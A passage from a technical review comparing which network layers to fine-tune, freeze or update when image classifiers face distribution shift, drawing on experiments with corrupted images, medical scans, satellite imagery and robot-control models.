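| Living-17, new kinds of animal | ImageNet | 92.8 | 93.2 (middle block) |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | ImageNet | 79.3 | 81.2 (middle block) |
| CIFAR-10, labels swapped in pairs | random | 85.9 | 93.8 (head) |
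| Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds | ImageNet | 88.0 | 89.9 (head) |
| CelebA, balanced hair colour and gender | ImageNet | 82.2 | 86.2 (head) |

The best block to fine-tune moves from the input end of the network to the output end as the shift moves from the inputs to the labels, which is consistent with the group's theorems about two-layer networks. The clearest case is swapped labels, where exchanging the head's weights for each pair of classes solves the task exactly, so the lower layers don't need to change.

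In the runs that began from ImageNet weights, the gains over full fine-tuning are modest, between 0.4 and 4.0 points. The gain on Living-17 is smaller than the standard error of the full fine-tuning result. The often-quoted gain of almost three points on corrupted images comes from a ResNet-26 trained only on CIFAR-10. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the gain on corrupted images was 0.9 points.

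Another weakness of the two subtype datasets is that both consist of ImageNet images, so the ImageNet model had already been trained on labelled pictures of the target subtypes. Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a CLIP vision transformer, which had not been trained on ImageNet labels. Tuning the third of its four groups of attention blocks gave 86.1%, compared with 77.3% for tuning all layers and 72.6% for tuning the last layers. This is better evidence for tuning the middle of the network than the original result.

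They also added random noise to the weights of one block of the CIFAR-10 network, so they knew where the fault was. Retraining that block worked better than retraining any other block or the whole network. This confirms that repairing only the faulty part can be best, although real shifts may not be confined to one block.

### Tissue slides and satellite images

The contrast was sharper on two natural shifts, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the network has to recognise tumours in slides from a new one. In FMoW, it has to recognise types of building and land use in satellite images from a new region, here Africa. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in both experiments, using only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW (one per class).

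With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tuning only the embedding layer gave 95.6% on the tissue slides, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers. On the satellite images, tuning only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers. These results fit the group's view that the shift in the tissue slides is close to input-level and the shift in the satellite images is close to feature-level.

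Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiments using AdamW for both source training and fine-tuning, and added a larger model, ViT-L/14:

| Layers trained on the target | Tissue, SGD | Tissue, AdamW | Satellite, SGD | Satellite, AdamW | Satellite, AdamW, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| all | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| embedding | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
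| first three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| head | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

On the tissue slides, the choice of layers hardly mattered with AdamW. The AdamW model scored 96.2% without any target training, while the best SGD model scored 95.6% with target training, so the way the source model was trained mattered more than which layers were adapted. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning of the smaller model with AdamW was unstable and did worse than no adaptation, while tuning only the last three blocks still helped. With ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning had the highest average, but its lead over tuning only the last three blocks was well within the variation between runs. ViT-L/14 also received larger images, so the difference from the smaller model's results can't be attributed to model size alone.

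### Brain scans from different machines

The advantage of early layers also appears in networks with no ImageNet pre-training. Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020), in *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, used 359 head scans from six types of magnetic resonance scanner (three manufacturers, each at two field strengths). They trained a U-net from random weights to outline the brain in scans from one scanner type, then adapted it to another.

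Their score measures how closely the predicted surface of the brain follows the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. Networks scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on their own type of scan. In the worst transfer, from one manufacturer's stronger scanner to another's weaker one, the score was 0.09. To compare methods across pairs of scanners, the researchers calculated how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered:

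$$D_R = \frac{D-D_B}{D_O-D_B}.$$

Here $D$ is the score after adaptation, $D_B$ the score without it, and $D_O$ the score of a network trained on the target type. In the worst transfer, $D_B$ was 0.09 and $D_O$ was 0.87, so a method that scored 0.70 would recover 78% of the loss.

Shirokikh and colleagues trained either the first three convolutional layers, the last three, or the whole network. The first and last groups had the same number of weights, so capacity can't explain a difference in their results. Training the first layers worked considerably better than training the last ones, on average across 30 pairs of scanner types. Training the first layers also beat training the whole network when the target data was a few slices of a single scan. The same trends held with a plainer U-net and with rotated and mirrored training images.

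These results fit later measurements by Wilm and colleagues, who found early U-net layers more sensitive to a change of scanner. The task suits training early layers especially well, because the definition of a brain's outline stays the same while the scan's intensities change. A new scanner combined with a new diagnosis would be a harder test.

### Why the advantage shrinks with more data

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training only the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, but its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the target set grew. Freezing layers reduces overfitting but makes the model less flexible. With more data, overfitting becomes less of a problem, while freezing a layer that isn't quite right does as much harm as before.

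A linear model with 100 weights shows the trade-off. Suppose the label noise has variance 1. Fitting all the weights to $n$ examples adds an expected squared error of about $100/n$. Fitting only ten adds about $10/n$, plus a fixed error of, say, 0.05 because the 90 frozen weights are slightly wrong. With 1,000 examples, training ten weights gives a lower error (0.06 compared with 0.10). With 10,000 examples, training all 100 does (0.01 compared with 0.051).

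The fixed error depends on the choice of block. Freezing the wrong layers can be worse than full fine-tuning, even with very little data. This happened when Lee and colleagues trained only the last three blocks on the tissue slides with SGD.

### Unfreezing from the bottom or the top

Gradual unfreezing eventually trains every layer, so it avoids a permanent choice of which layers to train. Lee and colleagues compared bottom-up and top-down unfreezing against full fine-tuning on the same seven shifts. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

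| Shift | Bottom-up | Top-down | All layers from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | 69.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, labels swapped | 81.9 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | 71.9 | 78.5 | 82.2 |

Bottom-up training did better than top-down on both kinds of corruption and worse on everything else, which agrees with the single-block results. Neither order reliably beat full fine-tuning. Top-down training never beat it, and bottom-up training beat it only on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by a margin smaller than its standard error.

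Gradual unfreezing loses the main benefit of freezing, because layers that should stay fixed eventually change. It also delays training of the layers that are unfrozen last. On CelebA, the head most needs to change, but bottom-up unfreezing trains the lower layers first, so they initially have to compensate for a wrong head. This may explain why bottom-up unfreezing scored ten points lower than full fine-tuning.

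All seven tasks keep the same set of classes, so the network starts with a trained head. A network with ImageNet weights usually needs a new, random head, so the better training order may differ. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024), in *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification*, tried both orders with three ImageNet-trained architectures. On their four X-ray datasets, top-down training did better in eight of the 12 comparisons and bottom-up in three, with one tie. A rule based on appearance alone would have predicted the reverse, because X-rays look very different from photographs.

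Again, neither order was dependable. On a set of chest X-rays, bottom-up training raised the average precision of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from 72.2% to 73.0%, but lowered VGG-19's from 72.4% to 65.5%. Training the head first and then all layers was safer with the ResNet and the DenseNet, where it matched or beat full fine-tuning in seven of eight X-ray comparisons. It never beat full fine-tuning with VGG-19.

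### Setting learning rates from gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block and extra labelled images to choose between them. Lee and colleagues proposed a rule, Auto-RGN, that needs a single run. For each layer, it divides the length of the gradient $g$ by the length of the weights $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}.$$

A high ratio means that the target images call for a large change relative to the layer's present weights. After each pass through the data, the rule rescales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. One way to rescale them is to divide by the largest ratio. With invented numbers and a base learning rate of 0.001, this gives:

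| Layer | Gradient length | Weight length | Ratio | Ratio / largest | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | 20 | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.00100 |
| middle | 0.1 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.00007 |
| last | 0.9 | 60 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.00050 |

The last layer has the largest gradient, but the first layer has the largest gradient relative to its size, so it keeps the full learning rate. The middle layer almost stops training. Without the rule, Adam would move the weights of all three layers at roughly similar speeds, because it largely cancels differences in gradient size.

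Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven shifts. Fine-tuning only the best single block still beat Auto-RGN on six of them, most clearly with swapped labels (93.8% against 87.7%). Auto-RGN also worked when the fault was artificial. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the first block, it gave that block's layers the highest learning rates and reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning. A second rule, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between images, was less reliable and reached only 17.3% with swapped labels.

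A layer can have a high ratio without fitting the new images badly, because its position and shape also affect the size of its gradient, as the gradients of convolutional filters show. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that half of a network's layers accounted for more than 90% of the total ratio, and that the pattern was similar across target tasks. To the extent that the pattern is the same for every task, it can't be used to identify the kind of shift. The ratios did respond to the fault in the noise experiment, but that fault was large and artificial.

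Results on medical images are mixed. In the X-ray comparison by Davila and colleagues, the rule beat full fine-tuning in eight of nine cases on the three larger datasets. On the smallest, with 587 training images of the upper arm, it did much worse with every architecture. ResNet-50 scored 74.7%, compared with 85.1% under full fine-tuning. This is surprising, since restricting change should help most when data are scarce. Training may have ended too soon, because the rule can only lower learning rates and the model was trained with early stopping and about ten updates per pass.

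Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos*, combined the rule with gradual freezing. They trained a new head on an ImageNet network, made all layers trainable, and then repeatedly froze those with the lowest ratios. The first layers and the head trained longest, while the middle layers froze early. They attribute this to the first layers having to adjust to the look of surgical video and the new head having to learn the instruments. Tuning a single contiguous block can't reproduce this pattern, because a block that covers both ends of the network also includes the middle. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) still uses Auto-RGN as a standard baseline.

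### Separate lower layers for each domain

A related choice is which layers to share when one network serves several domains. Designers usually share the lower layers and give each domain its own upper layers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared this with the reverse in *Rethinking Hard-Parameter Sharing in Multi-Domain Learning*, starting from ImageNet weights. Their five tasks were to distinguish types of aircraft, birds, cars, dogs and indoor scenes. Each domain had its own head and normalisation layers, and its own copy of 20% of the convolutional weights, from either the bottom or the top of the network.

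Giving each task its own lower layers worked better than giving each task its own upper layers in all 20 combinations of four architectures and five tasks. With ResNet-50, accuracy on birds was 69.3% with separate lower layers and 62.4% with separate upper layers. The version with separate lower layers did about as well as five independent networks and used 53 million weights in total, compared with 128 million.

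All five tasks use photographs, and copied early layers transfer almost perfectly between classes of photograph, so this result may not be evidence that early layers are specific to a domain. The distribution of weights could also explain the result. Upper layers are much wider, so the lowest 20% of a standard ResNet-50's convolutional weights cover roughly nine of its 16 residual blocks, while the highest 20% cover about one. The two versions therefore had equal numbers of separate weights but very different numbers of separate layers. Even separate filters chosen at random throughout the network beat separate upper layers in 18 of the 20 combinations.

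Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that wide upper layers have spare capacity for several tasks while narrow lower ones do not. Their result is useful for deciding how to divide a fixed number of weights among domains. It is weaker evidence about which layers a shift affects, because a comparison with equal numbers of layers might give a different result.

### Keeping the top and relearning the bottom

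Experiments on speech and text show that keeping the trained upper layers can help even when the domain doesn't change. *Train your classifier first* starts with a fully trained network, freezes its top layer, resets the layers below to new random weights, and retrains them on the same data. It then does the same with the top two layers frozen, and continues down the network until the error on held-out data stops falling.

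On recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal aloud, the top-down method reduced the share of wrong characters from 9.7% to 8.2%. Freezing the lowest layer and retraining the layers above raised the error rate to 10.5%, although the researchers ran this control only once. This increase is consistent with the fragile co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found. On a language-modelling task, the top-down method improved perplexity only slightly, from 65.6 to between 65.2 and 65.3. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

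The researchers think the upper layers work best partway through training and then begin to overfit. To test this, they saved the upper layers at different stages and trained new lower layers beneath them on unseen recordings. Upper layers saved around the eleventh pass gave the lowest error, and later ones gave higher errors.

Unlike bottom-up adaptation, this method discards the old lower layers, so it needs enough data to learn them again. It involves no pre-training on another dataset and no distribution shift, but it shows that new lower layers can learn features that suit an existing classifier. Tuning the first block on corrupted images requires the same thing.

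### Larger models

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of rank 8 have 16,000 trainable numbers in total, compared with a million in the layer itself. Choosing which layers to train then means choosing which layers get these matrices.

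The best choice of layers depends partly on the pre-trained model. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that learns which parts to adapt. The method mostly chose the final layers in CLIP, but it chose layers at all depths in a DINO model adapted to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In both models it favoured feedforward layers, perhaps only because they have more weights.

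*IRIS* proposes a way to decide, before any fine-tuning, how many layers to unfreeze. The researchers show a model striped patterns at 36 angles and test at each layer whether patterns at similar angles produce similar activations. This low-level structure remains strong through about the first 60% of the layers in DINOv3, but collapses after about the first 10% in AIMv2. Since the test uses no target images, it would recommend unfreezing the same number of layers for a new scanner as for new subtypes.

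*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) examines how five robot-control models, with between 93 million and 7 billion weights, adapt to different kinds of shift. Each model combines an image encoder, a language model and a part that produces movements. The researchers retrained each part alone and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original norm. In all five models, changes in appearance moved the image encoder's weights most, reworded instructions moved the language model's most, and new objects mainly affected the image encoder and the movement part.

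Weight movement can be misleading, because a large part may move to make up for errors elsewhere. Syed and colleagues therefore also tested whether movement was a useful guide to where to put LoRA weights. They changed appearance, layout, objects and instructions together and gave the largest model 16 million trainable weights. The model succeeded in 56.1% of trials with all of these weights in the most affected part, 62.4% with the same rank throughout, and 73.4% with the weights divided according to each part's estimated need. Full fine-tuning reached 74.6%. Training only one part is a poor choice when several things change at once, but the comparison didn't test a single kind of shift.

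On a real robot arm with changed lighting, the graded method succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and full fine-tuning in 25. In a second scene, with no further training, the graded method succeeded in 23 and full fine-tuning in nine. Full fine-tuning may have overfitted, since every method trained for ten passes without early stopping. The graded method had no advantage when clutter partly hid the object the arm had to find, succeeding in 16 of 30 trials compared with 19 for full fine-tuning. In that case, the estimated need for change was spread over the middle and upper layers of the image encoder.

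## Choosing layers and training order without labels from the new domain

With labelled target images, an engineer can retrain several different blocks and keep the version that does best on held-out examples. Without labels, the engineer can't compare accuracy on the target domain and has to choose the layers in advance or rely on another signal. The options also depend on whether any target images exist yet. A company that sells a wildlife classifier can't photograph every forest where its customers will put cameras, but a hospital with a new scanner soon has thousands of scans from it, even if no radiologist has labelled them.

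### Full fine-tuning and linear probing on unseen domains

Kumar and colleagues studied ten shifts, using target images only for the final test. They trained networks on source data and chose all settings by source accuracy. Two shifts went from CIFAR-10 to similar sets of photographs, one from sketches to other styles, two from old to new subtypes of a class, one from North American satellite images to African and European ones, and four from ImageNet to variants of it.

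On source data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. Under shift, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten shifts, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were designed to match the original datasets closely.

According to the group's theory, the random head does harm by distorting the features. Head-first training, which fits the head before training all layers together, averaged 85.7% accuracy on source data and 68.9% under shift, better than either method alone.

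These averages combine three kinds of starting weights. Grouping the results by starting weights gives the following average accuracies under shift, in per cent:

| Pre-training | Shifts | All layers | Head only | Head first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | 4 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 82.3 |
| CLIP | 5 | 49.5 | 62.4 | 64.6 |
| satellite images, without labels | 1 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

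With ImageNet weights, full fine-tuning and linear probing tied on average, because linear probing did much worse on CIFAR-10.1 and this cancelled its gains on the other three shifts. Most of the often-quoted seven-point gap therefore comes from results with CLIP weights. On Living-17 alone, which tests new subtypes of animals, full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 trailed linear probing by 4.4 points with ImageNet weights and 11.3 points with CLIP weights. Head-first training helped with ImageNet weights too.

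Linear probing also needs good features. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older ImageNet network with weaker features, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on the new animals and linear probing only 66%. They expected the same reversal with ImageNet weights on satellite images. Even the ImageNet results may overstate how well frozen features transfer, because pre-training had already included unlabeled images of the "new" animals.

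Even with early stopping, full fine-tuning was less accurate on average than linear probing. When the researchers used target accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. Full fine-tuning moved ahead only on the satellite images.

### How well head-first training holds up

As the theory predicts, head-first training changed the features much less than full fine-tuning did, by an average of 0.0011 compared with 0.0188 on source images of animals. Smaller steps may explain part of this difference, since the best learning rates after linear probing tended to be lower. But on the same dataset, head-first training did better than two simpler precautions, using a higher learning rate for the head and penalizing changes to the features.

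The method loses accuracy when the features need to change. On satellite images from the source region, head-first training reached 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning. Contrary to the theory, full fine-tuning on the satellite data changed the features more for images from new regions than for images from familiar ones. With CLIP weights on the animal dataset, head-first training recovered most of the accuracy lost to full fine-tuning but stayed about 1.5 points behind linear probing.

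*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) also found that head-first training changes features less and improves accuracy under shift. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) points out a drawback for anyone who combines several models. Linear probing has a single best solution, so every run begins its second stage from nearly the same place. The finished models are therefore similar, and combining them helps less. Head-first training also doesn't correct a biased training set, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with in-support shifts.

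### Unfreezing from the top early in training

Head-first training works from the top of the network down in two steps. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested a more gradual version. They unfroze one block at a time, starting at the output end, with a fixed number of updates between blocks. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT on pictures in one style and tested it on the same classes in other styles.

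With the best interval, accuracy on unseen styles rose by 4.30 points on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects, and by 2.72 points on DomainNet. When the source data were artworks, the best interval was about 50 updates. At that pace, all the blocks in a 12-block ViT would be training after roughly 600 updates. Much longer intervals lowered accuracy on both source and target data.

Finding the best interval this way requires target labels. Liu and Gurevych therefore looked for a signal in the source data and used the trace of the Fisher information,

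$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_w(y \mid x_i)\, \big\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x_i) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the source images, and $p_w(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x_i$. The trace is large when small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot. It changes rapidly at the start of training and then settles. The researchers used the number of updates before it settled as the interval. On DomainNet, this interval raised accuracy from 35.34% to 37.86%, close to the best possible gain, and beat 90% of randomly chosen intervals.

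Lee and colleagues found that top-down unfreezing never beat full fine-tuning, but they trained on labelled target images, where fitting the training data closely also helps on the test data. Liu and Gurevych tested on styles the network had never trained on, where fitting the source data closely can hurt test performance.

They suspect that gradual unfreezing protects pre-trained features in the same way as head-first training, but it must also help in some other way, because it improved networks that started from random weights. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such a network gained up to 3.25 points. With gradual unfreezing, gradients from small batches in these networks matched the gradient over the whole training set more closely early in training, so the networks may have learned fewer chance patterns.

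### Freezing the early blocks

Yun, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *SoMA*, kept the early blocks frozen throughout. They used DINOv2-L, a ViT with 24 blocks, and trained it to label every pixel in street scenes from a video game. They tested it on three sets of real street photographs. In a second task, the network learned to find objects in sunny daytime photographs and had to find them at night, in rain and in fog. The table shows the average scores on unseen domains as they added each part of their method:

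| Training | Labelling street scenes | Finding objects |
|---|---|---|
| all layers | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| first eight blocks frozen | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| and only minor components trained in the other blocks | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| and weight decay reduced gradually to zero | 68.3 | 54.3 |

Each weight matrix can be written as a sum, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which $\sigma_i$ determines how much each term contributes. The "minor components" are the terms with the smallest $\sigma_i$, and Yun and colleagues trained only the 16 smallest. They had found that removing small terms from DINOv2 mainly damaged its recognition of specific classes, such as dog breeds, while the large terms seemed to hold more general features.

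Freezing the early blocks added only 0.6 and 0.4 points, and its effect varied between classes. On one set of street photographs, the score for trains rose from 50.9 to 60.1, the score for cyclists and other riders fell from 63.2 to 56.4, and the average over all classes fell slightly. Freezing also cuts the number of trainable weights by a third, which could reduce overfitting regardless of which blocks are frozen. Freezing eight upper blocks instead would test whether this explains the gain. With the full method, freezing eight blocks gave the best score on Cityscapes, a set of German street photographs (71.8, compared with 70.6 for freezing none and 70.5 for freezing 16).

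On street scenes, the full method improved on full fine-tuning by 3.9 points with DINOv2-L but by only 0.7 with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101. The smallest DINOv2 model, with 22 million weights, gained 4.1 points, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Yun and colleagues attribute it to the broader pre-training of models such as DINOv2, which gives the method more to preserve. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training data.

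### Aligning the upper layers

If unlabelled target images are available, training can use them to make the network represent both domains alike. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, based their choice of layers on the copying experiments of Yosinski and colleagues. They started from an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They froze the first three layers as general and fine-tuned the next two. The last three layers had to classify the source images correctly and also produce similar features for both domains. The loss is

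$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=6}^{8} d_k^2(\mathcal{D}_s^\ell, \mathcal{D}_t^\ell),$$

where $J$ is the classification error on a labelled image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment. The distance between the source features $s$ and target features $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_k^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(s,s') + \mathbb{E}\,k(t,t') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(s,t).$$

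The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar features and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two source images, 0.5 between two target images and 0.3 between a source and a target image. The distance is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. If training raises the similarity across domains to 0.55 and leaves the others unchanged, the distance falls to zero.

Long and colleagues tested this on Office-31, which has 4,652 pictures of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Average accuracy was 70.1% without alignment, about 71% when they aligned one layer and 72.9% when they aligned all three. The gain was largest for transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures (61.6% to 68.5%). There was almost no gain between the two cameras, where accuracy was already above 95%.

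The copying experiments only weakly support freezing the first three layers here, because they changed only the classes, while Office-31 changes only the kind of photograph. Aljundi and Tuytelaars later found that some first-layer filters responded very differently to Amazon and webcam pictures. Freezing may still make sense with so few images, because it reduces overfitting. Long and colleagues themselves suggested aligning the convolutional layers as a next step.

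### Adapting lower layers and normalisation

Several later methods change the lower part of the network. *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts* (2021) adds three convolutional layers to the input end of a segmentation network. It tunes only these layers for each test image, so the network can correct for a change in appearance without altering its higher-level features. The bottom-up method of Eastwood and colleagues also starts with the lowest block when a camera or scanner changes.

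An even smaller change is to leave the filters alone and recompute the averages used in batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer turns a feature value $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on source images, and mean 16 and standard deviation 4 on images from a new camera. A value of 20 from the new camera is only one standard deviation above average, but with the old statistics the fraction comes to 5. With new statistics it is 1, which is the kind of value that later layers met in training.

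Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ requires images but no labels. A ResNet has batch normalisation at every depth, so the method adapts the whole network, but only by shifting and rescaling each feature. Standard ViTs normalise each token separately and store no such statistics, so the method does not apply to them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, showed that methods of this kind depend on large, balanced batches of test images. If nearly every image in a batch shows a cat, the new averages reflect cats as well as the camera, and normalisation removes some of the information that distinguishes cats from other classes. Some methods also train $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions more confident. One method they tested on VisDA ended up assigning all images to one or a few classes when the batches were unfavourable.

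Their own method avoids the problem by using as few as one labelled target image per class. It mixes the source statistics with statistics from those images and learns only the proportions. The simplest version learns 212 numbers for a ResNet-50, compared with 53,120 weights in the batch-normalisation layers. The statistics then stay fixed, so later batches can have any size or mixture of classes.

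### Updating the network on test images

Lee and colleagues tested which layers to update when unlabelled images arrive one at a time. They used variants of MEMO, which makes several altered copies of a test image and averages the network's predictions for them. It then adjusts the weights to make the averaged prediction $\bar p$ more confident by minimising its entropy, $-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)$. The entropy is 0.69 when the average is split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and 0.33 when it gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%.

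The researchers either reset the network after every image or let the updates accumulate. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images. The CIFAR-10 network had no ImageNet pre-training.

| Layers updated | CIFAR-10, reset | CIFAR-10, accumulated | ImageNet, reset | ImageNet, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| all | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| first layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
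| first two blocks (CIFAR-10) or first block (ImageNet) | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| head | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The early layers are not always the best ones to update, even when the shift is a corruption. When the model was reset after every image, updating all layers worked best on both datasets. When updates accumulated, however, updating all layers reduced ImageNet accuracy to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

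Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to distorted features. The objective allows the collapse because it rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right, so a network can satisfy it by giving every image the same confident answer. Resetting the network after each image prevents errors from carrying over into later updates. Without resets, updates to the first block probably accumulate more usefully because the same kind of corruption affects every image, so each image helps refine the same correction.

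The experiment doesn't show how to find the right block without labels. On ImageNet, updating the first layer alone brought no gain, and the researchers needed labels to see that updating the whole first block worked better. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that the best layers to update depend on both the shift and the adaptation objective. Its method, GALA, measures how well each layer's gradients are aligned and, for each test image, updates only the best-aligned layer. Across several datasets, networks and objectives, GALA did better than updating all layers.

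### Bringing back the ImageNet network

Adaptation usually starts from a network already trained on the source domain, and that training may have removed something useful. Zhang, Shen and Foo (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Pre-Trained Networks in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, considered a client who receives a source-trained network from a vendor but not the source images. The client can still download the ImageNet weights the vendor started from.

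To find out whether source training had discarded useful features, they fitted a new classifier to labelled target images, using either the original ImageNet ResNet-50 or the source-trained version. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for three pairs of styles from Office-Home:

| Source and target | ImageNet network | After source training |
|---|---|---|
| clip art to photographs | 86.0 | 83.3 |
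| art to clip art | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| photographs to art | 81.2 | 81.8 |

Source training lost useful information for the first pair, which makes sense because ImageNet photographs resemble the target photographs more than clip art does. For the other two pairs, it improved the features or left them much the same.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses both networks to guess labels for the target images. The ImageNet network stays frozen and assigns each image to the class whose average features are most similar to the image's own. The method keeps a guess if both networks agree, or if they disagree and only one is confident. The source-trained network then trains on the kept guesses with its classifier frozen. Its improved predictions give better class averages for the ImageNet network, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

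Adding the original ImageNet network to existing adaptation methods changed their average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.9 points across four benchmarks. Adding Swin-B, a stronger ImageNet-trained transformer, raised it by 1.4 to 9.4 points. Most of the larger gains therefore come from the better second network rather than from recovering what source training had discarded.

### Whether to change or protect the early layers

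Some of these methods change the early layers and others freeze them, a difference that Yun and colleagues explain by whether target images are available. Training can use target images to fit the early layers to the new camera or weather, but without them it can fit those layers only to the source's appearance. For example, a network trained on video-game streets might tune its early filters to the game's clean textures and then respond less well to real roads, which freezing the early blocks prevents.

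The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Yun and colleagues froze blocks of DINOv2 for street scenes, while Lee and colleagues updated blocks of smaller convolutional networks for corrupted images. A direct test would compare the same choices of layers with and without target images, using one network and one shift. The quality of the early features also matters. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning without target images still worked better than linear probing when the pre-trained features were weak.

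Engineers can sometimes imitate a shift before they have any images of it. In their 2026 CLIP experiments, Nie and colleagues replaced only the lowest layers with ones trained on attacked ImageNet images, which made the model much more robust on other datasets. Changing early layers without target images can therefore help if the training images include the right kind of alteration, such as blur, noise or an attack.

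Having target images is also not a sufficient reason to change the early layers, because the shift may lie elsewhere. *Exploring Test Time Adaptation for Subcortical Segmentation of the Fetal Brain* (2025) describes a method for ultrasound scans, LayerInspect, that makes no assumption about depth. It scores each filter by

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\, z_n\right|,$$

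where $z_n$ is the filter's output for example $n$ and $L$ is an entropy loss that needs no labels. A filter scores highly if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to it. The method updates the layers whose scores differ most between source and target scans. It needs the source scores only once, at the end of source training, so a hospital could use it without receiving any of the original patients' scans.

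## Field studies of medical images, camera traps and other specialised data

Most of the experiments so far used photographs, or drawings of things that also appear in photographs. A chest X-ray differs from an ImageNet photograph in both what it shows and how it looks. Doctors may base a diagnosis on a few small spots or a pale patch, whereas most ImageNet photographs have one obvious subject. Medical images are a harder test of the belief that early ImageNet features suit any picture.

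### Retinal photographs and small networks

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, trained two large convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four much smaller ones with four or five convolutional layers. They trained each network with and without ImageNet weights. They used about 250,000 retinal photographs for training and 70,000 from other patients for testing, as well as 223,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. All the tests measured ordinary accuracy and included no images from new hospitals.

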